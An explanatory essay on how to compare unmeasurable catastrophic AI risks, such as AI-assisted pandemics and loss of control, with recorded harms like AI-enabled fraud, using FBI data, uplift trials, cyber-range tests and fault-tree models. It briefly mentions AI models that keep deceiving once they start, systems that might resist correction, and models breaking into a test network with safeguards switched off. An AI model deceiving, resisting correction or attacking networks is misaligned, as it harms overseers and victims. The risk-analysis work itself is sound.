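# Weighing catastrophic risks that cannot be measured against present harms from bad actors

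## Why some catastrophic risks cannot be measured

Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm, such as a pandemic started with an engineered virus or the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Analysts study it with methods from insurance, engineering and economics. Most of these methods begin by counting past cases, but some catastrophes have none. Governments must still decide how much to spend on preventing them, and the same money could go to reducing harms that happen every day and are well documented.

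Suppose an official has one budget for reducing harm from AI. The official has records of crimes in which people used AI, such as frauds with cloned voices and intrusions into company networks. The official also has a warning that the same technology could help someone start a pandemic, or that AI systems could one day escape human control. Neither of the events in the warning has ever happened. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) reports the AI researcher Mark Riedl's point that attention and research funding are limited, which seems to force a choice between these concerns.

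### What the official would like to calculate

Sætra and Danaher borrow their definition of risk from risk managers, who treat it as the combination of an event's probability and its consequence. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply each possible loss by its probability, a number from 0 to 1, and add up the results. The total is the expected loss.

In an invented example, fraud strikes 10,000 people a year and costs each of them $5,000, so the expected loss is $50 million a year. A disaster that would cost $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year, so its expected loss is $100 million, twice as much. But to decide where to spend more, an official needs the marginal benefit, meaning the loss that the next sum of money would prevent. If another $1 million of policing prevents 600 frauds, it saves $3 million. If another $1 million of disease surveillance cuts the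 chance of the disaster by 1%, from 1 in 1,000 to 0.99 in 1,000, it saves $1 million on average. The next $1 million therefore prevents more loss if it goes to policing, even though the disaster has the larger expected loss.

If the disaster's probability is instead 1 in 100 and surveillance cuts it by the same proportion, the saving rises to $10 million and surveillance comes first. At 1 in 10,000, the saving falls to $100,000. The ranking depends on this probability, and nobody can check it the way the official can check the fraud figures against police records.

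### Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. A gambler can work out the chance of rolling a six from the symmetry of the die. A fire insurer has to use records of many similar buildings to calculate the chance that one will burn. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can use neither method, because too few other decisions are similar enough to compare. The manufacturer has to make an estimate, and may also judge how good that estimate is. Knight called the first two cases, which can be measured, "risk" and the third "uncertainty".

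In practice, measuring a risk depends on being able to group it with similar cases. An insurer who knows how losses are distributed over a large group of buildings can pool them, so that unpredictable fires become a fairly steady annual cost. This doesn't work for a nearly unique situation, because there aren't enough similar cases to form a group.

Knight treated the distinction as one of degree, because nothing is wholly unique and a loose enough definition of similarity will always place an event in some group. An analyst could classify the loss of control over AI as a case of new technology, an industrial accident, or one species displacing another, and would get a different frequency each time. Knight also observed that a person facing a single decision treats an estimate much like any other probability, so the lack of a measurement does not excuse anyone from acting. Most single decisions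 belong to a lifetime of similar ones in which gains and losses partly cancel, but Knight made an exception for decisions that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake.

Later usage did not follow Knight's vocabulary. "Catastrophic risk" now often names what Knight would have called an uncertainty.

### Randomness and ignorance

Risk analysts distinguish uncertainty that comes from randomness (aleatoric) from uncertainty that comes from ignorance (epistemic). *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates the difference with a die. An observer has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The observer doesn't know which face will land up because the roll is random, and doesn't know what the other three faces show because they are hidden. Turning the die over to look at them would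 remove the epistemic uncertainty but not the aleatoric uncertainty.

Most real problems mix randomness and ignorance. Lohn puts cyber intrusions towards the random end because they happen often enough for statistics and analysts can trace their causes step by step, although attackers' motives and new methods still leave much unknown. Lohn argues that ignorance dominates in existential risks from AI, and good measurements do not necessarily help. Lohn cites evidence that AI models which had begun to deceive kept doing so 85% of the time, but experts still do not know when a model would start to deceive or how society would respond.

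Some of this ignorance may last. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) attributes it partly to a lack of historical data and partly to how developers make the systems. They grow a model from data and computing power, and research into its inner workings has so far explained only a little of its behaviour.

The line between the two sources is less firm than the die example suggests. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, and aleatory if not. The US National Academies, in a review of earthquake hazard analysis, likewise accepted that the classification depends on the model. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the boundary as a modelling choice. An analyst can therefore mislead without meaning to. Someone who writes that "2% of attackers succeed,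 at random" treats ignorance about attackers as randomness, and the figure will look better founded than it is.

### Deep uncertainty

Experts may lack an agreed model of a risk as well as its probabilities. The research organisation RAND, in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, uses the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of the model of how a system works, the probabilities of its key variables, and the value of the possible outcomes. The case in the official's second folder meets all three conditions. Experts dispute whether a highly capable AI system would resist correction and how likely that is, and citizens may disagree about how many prevented frauds are worth a small cut in the chance of human extinction. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that analysts of catastrophic AI risk usually convey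 such disagreement through narrative and scenarios, without explicit probabilities, which makes their work hard to use for setting priorities.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem starts before anyone estimates a probability, with the list of things that could go wrong. A regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver knows what liver damage looks like and only has to find out how often the drug causes it. For the most capable AI systems, nobody can write the full list, and an event has to be identified before anyone can estimate its probability. The paper therefore sorts events into those that have occurred, those that someone has imagined but that have not occurred, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, and those that nobody has imagined.

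Moving an event into that group is useful in practice. Carpenter and colleagues point to a US terrorism insurance programme that asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Insurers can do this because the scenario fixes the place, the dose and the wind. An expected-loss calculation also needs the probability of the attack, which the scenario does not provide. Carpenter and colleagues want underwriters to estimate that too, by judgement.

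### Three obstacles to a probability

A missing record is the most obvious obstacle to measuring a risk, but it can sometimes be overcome. Humanity has never gone extinct, so *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humanity has survived to limit how high the natural extinction rate could be. If that rate is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 0.000069, or roughly 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about one in a million. Higher natural extinction rates are therefore very hard to reconcile with humanity's survival. A less demanding standard, which rules out any rate that gave humanity less than a one in ten chance of lasting this long, lowers the bound to 1 in 87,000 a year.

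This calculation requires a long record of a process that has not grown more dangerous. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say it offers no similar guarantee for risks humanity's ancestors did not face, such as nuclear or biological warfare. For a ten-year-old technology, a decade without catastrophe rules out only annual probabilities above about one in five, by the one-in-ten standard. Even that bound assumes the danger is constant, although the technology keeps improving. Carpenter and colleagues describe a RAND exercise, published in 2024, in which teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack, and a language model made little difference to how well they did. That finding applies only to the models the teams used and cannot be used to estimate a rate for later ones.

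The remaining obstacle applies only to the worst outcomes, which would leave nobody to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this biases estimates drawn from history. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Among 100 planets like Earth, 50 would have no eruption. The other 50 would have one, and people would survive on five of them. That leaves 55 planets with people to examine the rocks, and only five of these, about 9%, would show an eruption. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. As the chance of surviving an eruption falls towards zero, the ratio of the true chance to the estimate grows without limit.

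Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this argument overlooks survival itself as evidence about the rate. If there were also 100 calmer planets, each with only a 5% chance of the eruption, people would remain on 95 or 96 of them, compared with 55 of the dangerous ones. Survivors who do not know which kind of planet they live on should therefore think the calmer kind more likely. Thomas argues that over a long record this effect cancels the bias, so the observed frequency is a sound guide to the rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had also tested how much the bias affected their own bound. In their simplest model, the correction was always less than a factor of two, and the bound failed badly only if intelligent observers need a long and nearly fixed time to appear, which they considered implausible.

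Thomas is more convincing in this exchange about risks with a long geological record, such as asteroids and volcanoes. The reply helps little with new technologies, and Thomas concedes that analysts have little to go on when a catastrophe would be of a new kind. It also doesn't solve the simpler problem that forecasters of extinction can't learn from their errors each year, as forecasters of fraud do. Years without an extinction are consistent with many different rates, and nobody would be alive to revise the forecast after one occurred.

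### Who causes the harm, and whether anyone has counted it

Estimates of catastrophic risk are hard to come by, and their meaning depends on how the term is defined. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines it as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Existential risk, the chance of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, is a subset. A pandemic that killed 50 million people would be catastrophic by Chin's definition but not existential if humanity recovered. Laws and company policies set their own thresholds, so two figures for "catastrophic risk" may describe different events. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both believers and critics use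 the two terms loosely, and proposed keeping "existential" for extinction alone.

Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with a technology, from fraud to mass-casualty attacks. Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against human intentions and cannot be corrected. Whether a harm is immediate or speculative is a separate question, as a few cases show, though public debate tends to treat misuse as immediate and loss of control as speculative.

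| | Past cases to count | No past cases to count |
|---|---|---|
| **People cause the harm on purpose** | Fraud, network intrusions | A pandemic started with AI's help |
| **An AI system causes harm nobody intended** | Discriminatory decisions by automated systems | Loss of control over advanced AI |

People debating these risks most often misplace the top right cell. Chin classes biological weapons made with AI's help as intentional harm by humans, a description that also fits fraud. Swoboda and colleagues list these weapons among the main routes to extinction and note that, unlike a takeover by a misaligned system, this route does not require an all-powerful AI. An AI-assisted pandemic is therefore misuse, but it has no more of a track record than a machine takeover. The lower left cell holds ordinary faults, which are not loss of control. Sætra and Danaher tentatively rate bias and discrimination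 as extremely likely, and runaway AI as unlikely but very high in impact.

An official who decides to put bad actors first therefore still has to decide how to split the budget between harms that have been recorded and harms that have not. That decision raises the questions of how to describe a risk without data and how to compare it with a risk that has data.

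## How harm from bad actors is measured, and where the data stop

Officials need to know how much harm would not have happened without AI, but crime records don't include that figure. Analysts estimate it in four steps. They add up the losses that victims report, correct for unreported crimes, estimate the share in which the criminal used AI, and estimate how much of that share AI caused. Each step relies on weaker data than the one before.

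### Reported crimes and losses

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collects complaints from the US public through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints and $20.9 billion in losses for 2025. Losses rose 26% from the year before, and internet-enabled fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of the 2025 total.

According to Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025), only about 256,000 of the nearly 860,000 complaints in 2024 involved a loss. The article puts the average victim's loss at $19,372, but that is the total loss divided by all complaints. Dividing by only the complaints with a loss gives about $65,000.

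Some recorded losses are also too low. The FBI received 3,611 complaints about ransomware, software that blocks access to a computer system until the victim pays, with total losses of $32 million. The FBI calls that total artificially low because it normally excludes lost business, wages and repairs, and because some organisations give no figure at all.

### Crimes that victims never report

Analysts usually estimate unreported crime with a victim survey. For fraud, interviewers ask a random sample of people whether they lost money to it and whether they told the authorities. If victims reported a fifth of all losses, the true total is five times the recorded one.

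Correcting recorded losses for underreporting requires the share of losses that victims reported, which can differ greatly from the share of victims who reported. Suppose one victim in four reports, and those who report lost $1,000 each while the others lost $250 each. For every $1,000 recorded, another $750 is unrecorded, so the true total is 1.75 times the recorded one. Multiplying the recorded total by four would give more than twice the true total.

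### Crimes in which the offender used AI

In its 2025 figures, the FBI labeled 22,364 complaints as related to AI. These were 2.2% of all complaints, and their losses of $893 million were 4.3% of all losses. The label means only that the complaint mentions AI.

| Type of crime | Complaints that mention AI | Losses in those complaints | All reported losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million | $8,649 million |
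| Business email compromise (fraudulent payment requests to firms) | 135 | $30 million | $3,047 million |
| Data breaches, ransomware, other malware, botnets and SIM swaps | 144 | $6.3 million | $518 million |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $122 million |
| Harassment and stalking | 763 | $1.4 million | $28 million |

The FBI's full breakdown by crime type adds up to only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints, so these rows are incomplete.

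SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", since victims often cannot tell that a criminal used AI. The FBI argues that the gap between the $632 million in investment fraud labelled as AI-related and the total of more than $8 billion shows how many victims fail to recognize the use of AI. But frauds committed without AI would produce the same gap. The label can also overcount losses, because someone who bought shares in a fictitious AI company might mention AI in the complaint even if the fraudster never used it. The true figure is probably, but not certainly, higher than $893 million.

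The AI label is probably least reliable for intrusions, because a company may never learn whether an intruder used an AI model, whereas a person may recognise a cloned voice once the fraud comes to light. The FBI lists 16 ransomware complaints that mention AI, with combined losses of $0. Financial losses do not measure the harm that abuse causes. The 214 AI-labelled complaints about crimes against children carry total losses of $9,866.

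Researchers also build collections of individual incidents. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of more than 12,000 cyber incidents involving AI that aimed to find out which parts of an attack AI makes cheaper. These collections help researchers learn how criminals work, but they can't show how often such incidents happen, because nobody knows how many similar ones the collectors missed.

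### Losses that would not have happened without AI

A fraudster who writes emails with a chatbot might have succeeded with emails written by hand. If AI multiplies the number of successful frauds by *r*, the share of AI-assisted frauds that would not otherwise have happened is (*r* − 1)/*r*. That share is 9% if *r* is 1.1, 50% if *r* is 2, and 80% if *r* is 5. The multiplier must include AI's effect on both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds. The FBI notes that investment fraudsters use AI to generate thousands of different conversations quickly, so the effect on attempts may be larger.

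The growth in total losses is not enough to determine the value of *r*. Losses reported to the FBI rose by about 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, before most people had access to AI chatbots, and by 26% in 2025. Cryptocurrency, organised scam centres and a greater willingness to report could all have raised reported losses, and the yearly totals do not separate their effects from those of AI.

Murray and colleagues begin with a baseline, the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, and then estimate how much AI adds. They acknowledge that there is very little data on harm traceable to AI to check the result against.

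### A worked example

The calculation below starts from the $17.7 billion in fraud losses the FBI recorded. The ranges for the other steps are illustrative assumptions.

| Quantity | Assumption | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported fraud losses | None | $17.7 billion | $17.7 billion | 1 |
| All fraud losses | Victims report 20% to 50% of losses | $35.4 billion | $88.5 billion | 2.5 |
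| Losses to fraud that used AI | AI played a part in 5% to 40% | $1.8 billion | $35.4 billion | 20 |
| Losses that AI caused | 10% to 60% would not have happened otherwise | $0.18 billion | $21.2 billion | 120 |

Allowing for error in all three assumptions turns the single figure into a range whose top is 120 times its bottom. These extremes require all three assumptions to be wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely if the errors are independent. If each assumption's range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined 90% range runs from about $0.5 billion to $8 billion, still an 18-fold spread.

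Most of the spread comes from the two steps that involve AI. Under these assumptions, an official would gain more from finding out how often fraudsters use AI, and what difference it makes, than from a better victim survey.

### Why a count of software flaws is not a count of harm

Security researchers publish the software flaws they find in a common list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each flaw an identifier. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the firm is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws.

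A security flaw does no damage until someone exploits it, and by VulnCheck's count attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws. The number of flaws found can rise even as harm falls, if the people who find them fix them before attackers exploit them. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws found with AI. A VulnCheck researcher concluded that, for now, AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. Some of the flaws found with AI were new, however, and attackers may still exploit them.

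The share of published flaws that attackers exploit has held steady at 1.4%, but because the total has grown, the number exploited would have doubled, from about 670 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, advises against dividing exploited flaws by published ones. Published flaws have multiplied partly because more organisations can now issue identifiers, which does not affect how many flaws attackers use.

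Even the number of exploited flaws is a poor measure of losses, because attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands. They also keep using old flaws. In the first week of September 2026, the scoreboard's sensors recorded attempts to exploit flaws published in 2017 and 2018. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends that security teams consider evidence of exploitation, which of their systems are exposed, and what an intrusion would do to the business. Estimating harm requires the same information for every organisation at risk.

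### Uplift trials

Crime records cannot show what criminals would have achieved without AI, so researchers use experiments to measure uplift, which is how much a tool increases an attacker's chance of success. They randomly assign volunteers to a treatment group that has the tool or a control group that does not. Both groups attempt the same task, and the researchers compare an outcome they chose in advance. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the tool is the likely cause of any difference too large to attribute to chance.

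The 2024 RAND exercise tested planning on paper. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could do the work in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The treatment group of 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, which ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The control group of 76 had only the internet. Assessors judged the results without knowing each participant's group.

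The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. The difference was not significant.

The trial does not rule out that AI made a difference. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with both a large hindrance and a substantial benefit. Because so few people finished, the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. By the standard formula, a trial would need just over 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

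Other results from the trial lean towards a small benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues used a statistical model of all the tasks together to estimate that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. By the formula above, a multiplier of 1.4 would mean that about 30% of the AI group's successes depended on AI. The researchers devised this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

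The trial tested mid-2025 models, and newer ones are far more capable. Participants often struggled because the models gave them wrong answers, a weakness later models may not have. Lack of manual skill also held people back, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial did not cover experts or measure how many people would attempt such work with harmful intent.

### A test without a control group

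The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports AISI's results for its hardest range, a company network with no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models named in the title broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A model first beat the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April 2026.

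In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Luck is unlikely to explain this result, because a model that succeeded less than 78% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12.

The test conditions leave much more room for doubt. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra extra access at the start. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in public use. Still, a criminal might get around the safeguards, and many real networks have weaker protection than this one. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber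 test in five hours*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

This test measured what a model can do alone, not how much it helps an attacker (uplift). To calculate uplift, researchers would need to know how often people without AI break into the same network. An attacker with no training would presumably almost never succeed without AI, making the uplift very large. The uplift might be small for a skilled team, mainly saving time and money.

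The British result is compatible with the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues studied people using older models for work that requires manual skill, while the institute studied newer models doing work done entirely on computers. The trial is therefore not a reason to dismiss the biological risk from late-2026 models, and the hacking result is not evidence that those models would help a novice in a laboratory.

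### Frequent losses and rare attacks

The best-measured harms from misuse are frequent, fairly small losses. The FBI received 72,984 complaints of investment fraud in 2025. If such complaints arrive independently, chance would typically move that count by about 270, or less than 0.4%. Under-reporting distorts the count far more. But if the reporting rate changes slowly, an official can compare one year with the next, or a region that tried a new policy with one that did not. The largest losses are harder to measure, even in fraud, because a few of them can make up much of the total.

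Most years on record have no mass-casualty attacks. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. The bound is loose because the record is short. Twenty years without an attack would have an 82% chance of occurring if the annual probability were 1 in 100, and a 99.8% chance if it were 1 in 10,000, so such a record does little to distinguish between those probabilities.

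The bound also assumes that attackers' tools do not improve. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* similarly criticizes the standard methods for cyber risk, which analysts developed for human attackers with relatively stable abilities.

An uplift trial supplies only a multiplier, so it cannot establish the baseline risk of an attack. If AI made a biological attack 1.4 times as likely, a baseline of 1 in 10,000 a year would become 1.4 in 10,000, and a baseline of 1 in 100 would become 1.4 in 100. An analyst needs a source other than a count of past attacks to choose between those baselines.

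## Building a probability from a chain of events

Each step leading to a disaster may have happened before, even if the disaster itself never has. A new type of nuclear reactor has no record of accidents, but engineers know how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the probability of each step and combines these estimates into a probability for the whole disaster. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* traces its first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975 to estimate the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear power plant.

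### Fault trees and event trees

The study combined two kinds of diagram. One, the fault tree, starts from the disaster and works back to its causes. The analyst writes "cooling fails" at the top, asks what could cause that, and repeats the question for each answer until reaching parts with known failure rates. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur together. If they are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities, so two pumps that each fail 1 time in 100 will both fail 1 time in 10,000. An OR gate joins causes that can each produce the failure alone. For two independent causes, the probability that at least one occurs is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). Subtracting P(A)P(B) avoids double-counting the cases in which both occur.

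An event tree starts from a first failure, such as a burst pipe, and works forward. At each safety system, it splits into a branch where the system works and a branch where it fails. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 100, and the containment building then fails 1 time in 10, the worst branch has a probability of about one in a million a year. Analysts often use a fault tree to work out the chance of failure at a split.

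The physicist Harold Lewis led a group that reviewed the study for the commission. In 1978 the group endorsed using fault and event trees but concluded that the study had greatly understated its error ranges. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. A tree can help engineers find a plant's weak points even when the final probability is unreliable.

### A worked example

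The same arithmetic applies to a deliberate attack. Suppose people attempt 20 mass-casualty attacks a year, and each attempt requires three steps that succeed with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so 20 attempts a year produce an average of 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century.

Now suppose AI raises the number of attempts by half and doubles the chance of success at the first two steps. The result is 30 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.06 disasters a year. The risk has grown sixfold although no single input has more than doubled. An uplift trial that covered only one of these steps would miss most of the increase.

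### When one step affects the next

This calculation assumes that success at one step has no bearing on the next. In practice, attackers who pass the first step are more likely to be skilled, and skilled attackers also do better at later steps. The table splits the original 20 attempts between two groups without changing the average chance at any step.

| | Share of attempts | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | All three steps |
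|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 10% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.083 |
| Unskilled attackers | 90% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.00006 |
| All attempts | 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0084 |

Twenty attempts now produce 0.17 disasters a year, nearly 17 times the earlier answer.

Multiplication still works if each step's probability is calculated only for the attackers who reach that step. Skilled people make 10% of all attempts, but 55% of those that pass step 1 and 93% of those that pass step 2. The probabilities to multiply are therefore 0.1, 0.325 and about 0.26, and their product is again 0.0084.

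Dependence can also lower the risk, for example if success at the first step alerts the police. An analyst who knows only the three averages can't rule out any figure from zero to one disaster a year. The upper limit is one because the share of attempts that complete all three steps can't exceed the share that complete the hardest step, and 20 × 0.05 = 1.

Safety systems have the same problem. If the two pumps are in the same basement and a flood has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling both, cooling fails about 11 times in 10,000 instead of once. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependence.

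### SaferAI's models of cyber attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, applies this approach to cybercrime. It presents nine models, each for one kind of attacker, target and method, ranging from an amateur sending fraudulent emails to a state stealing secrets. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. To estimate the chance of success, the team broke each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that hackers use.

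The team first estimated a baseline in which attackers had no significant help from AI. One model covers ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees. It starts from an estimated 700 "affiliates", people or groups who attack with ransomware supplied by others. The team assumed that 200 of these were groups of about ten professionals, and that 40% of those groups attacked firms of this size. Of the groups that did, it assumed that 40% both encrypted and stole data, and that 29% of those broke in through a software flaw. That left about 10 groups, with a range from 1 to 40.

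To estimate the number of attempts, the team considered how much work a group could handle (150 a year), how many successes attackers had achieved in the past (350), and how many successes a group would need to stay motivated (400). It settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500. With a success rate of about 10%, the central figures give 2,000 attempts and 200 successful attacks a year. The ends of the two ranges give anywhere from 75 to 20,000 attempts.

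This baseline starts from real cases, but much of it is judgement. LockBit, a large ransomware operation, had about 2,500 victims in four years and 190 affiliates, or roughly three victims per affiliate each year. In the model, each group has 20 a year. The model's figure is higher partly because the team treated three or four successes as one person's yearly output and multiplied by ten.

Some of the errors may cancel out, because the team calculated its figure of 350 attempts by dividing past successes by the assumed 10% success rate. If the true rate were 5%, the same calculation would give 700 attempts and the same number of successes. Because the two inputs are linked, a simulation that varied them separately would exaggerate the uncertainty.

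To estimate uplift, the team linked the inputs to AI models' scores on two sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. For the ransomware model described above, nine cybersecurity experts estimated what each input would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve everything up to a given task's difficulty. For the other eight models, the team had a language model make these estimates while playing five different experts.

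The team then combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run picks one expert, draws a value for every input from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplies the values. The results form a distribution of expected yearly losses. Multiplying the most likely values would understate the average, because the ranges extend further above those values than below them. For example, if the number of groups could be anywhere from 1 to 40 and was most likely 10, the team's formula would give a mean of (1 + 4 × 10 + 40)/6 = 13.5.

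The AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine models. The largest increase was for fraudulent emails from amateurs. The increases came mainly from more attackers or attempts in some models, and from a higher chance of success or greater damage in others.

Estimated risk fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large firms. Murray and colleagues think this is partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed high values and lowered the average. That part of the fall comes from the method and isn't evidence that AI makes espionage less dangerous.

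In the one model that both groups assessed, the human experts estimated a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts, in some cases more than ten times larger. The other eight models may therefore understate the effect of AI. But all nine assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards and that defenders do not adapt, which raises the estimates. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions. Its estimates for an AI system able to solve every test task were higher still, and are probably a better guide to the AI models of late 2026.

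### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram that represents dependence directly. Each uncertain quantity is a node, and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. In the attack example, a node for the attacker's skill with arrows to all three steps would reproduce the result in the table.

The network also lets an analyst update an estimate as evidence arrives. Before an attack, the chance that the attacker is skilled is 10%. Once the attacker has passed the first step, that chance becomes 0.1 × 0.55 / 0.1 = 55% by Bayes' rule, and the estimated danger from that attacker rises with it.

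SaferAI uses a simple network in which each step depends on the previous step and on the AI system's test score. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* compares this with a fuller network that Krystal Jackson and colleagues proposed in 2026. Jackson's network estimates whether an AI-assisted cyber threat crosses a set level of risk, at which a regulator might demand an audit or a pause in deployment. It includes defences as nodes, so an analyst can see how much a particular safeguard would help.

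The extra detail requires many more numbers. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a standard network cannot represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Analysts can represent these responses by adding time steps, but each step requires more estimates.

### Searching for hazards more widely

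SaferAI's approach examines a few scenarios closely, whereas *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts with an AI system and searches for all the ways it could cause harm. A workbook guides assessors through the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors consider what could go wrong because of either the system's competence or its incompetence. They trace paths from the system to possible harms, and from harms back to the features that would make them possible, and they record their reasoning and doubts.

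For the likelihood of each harmful scenario, the framework suggests this formula:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Multiplying the invented probabilities 0.5, 0.01 and 0.02 gives 0.0001. Assessors place each scenario in a broad band of likelihood instead of giving a precise figure, and rate its severity on a scale from marginal to globally catastrophic. Bands make it harder to claim more precision than the evidence allows, but one risk may be several times as likely as another in the same band, which matters when an official has to choose between them.

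The wider search should miss fewer dangers, but Murray and colleagues object that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. The formula also combines the number of attackers and their attempts into one probability of misuse, whereas SaferAI estimates them separately. An official could use the broad framework to find scenarios and a detailed model to examine the most serious ones.

### What the experts have not settled

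*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The experts had not agreed on which kind of diagram suits which risk. If two teams model the same attack with different kinds of diagram, their answers are hard to compare.

Another open question was how to handle dependence between inputs. Most current models assume independence, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Five inputs have 10 pairs that might be linked, and ten inputs have 45, so modeling every link could add so many guesses that the result became less reliable. Some participants also doubted that more detailed models were worthwhile when the data were so poor, since detail can make a weak estimate look accurate.

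The experts found no satisfactory way to check a finished model. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but there are no such records for a catastrophe that has not happened. Analysts can test whether small changes to the inputs overturn the result, and can check individual steps against uplift trials. These tests may expose a bad model, but a model can pass them and still give the wrong overall probability.

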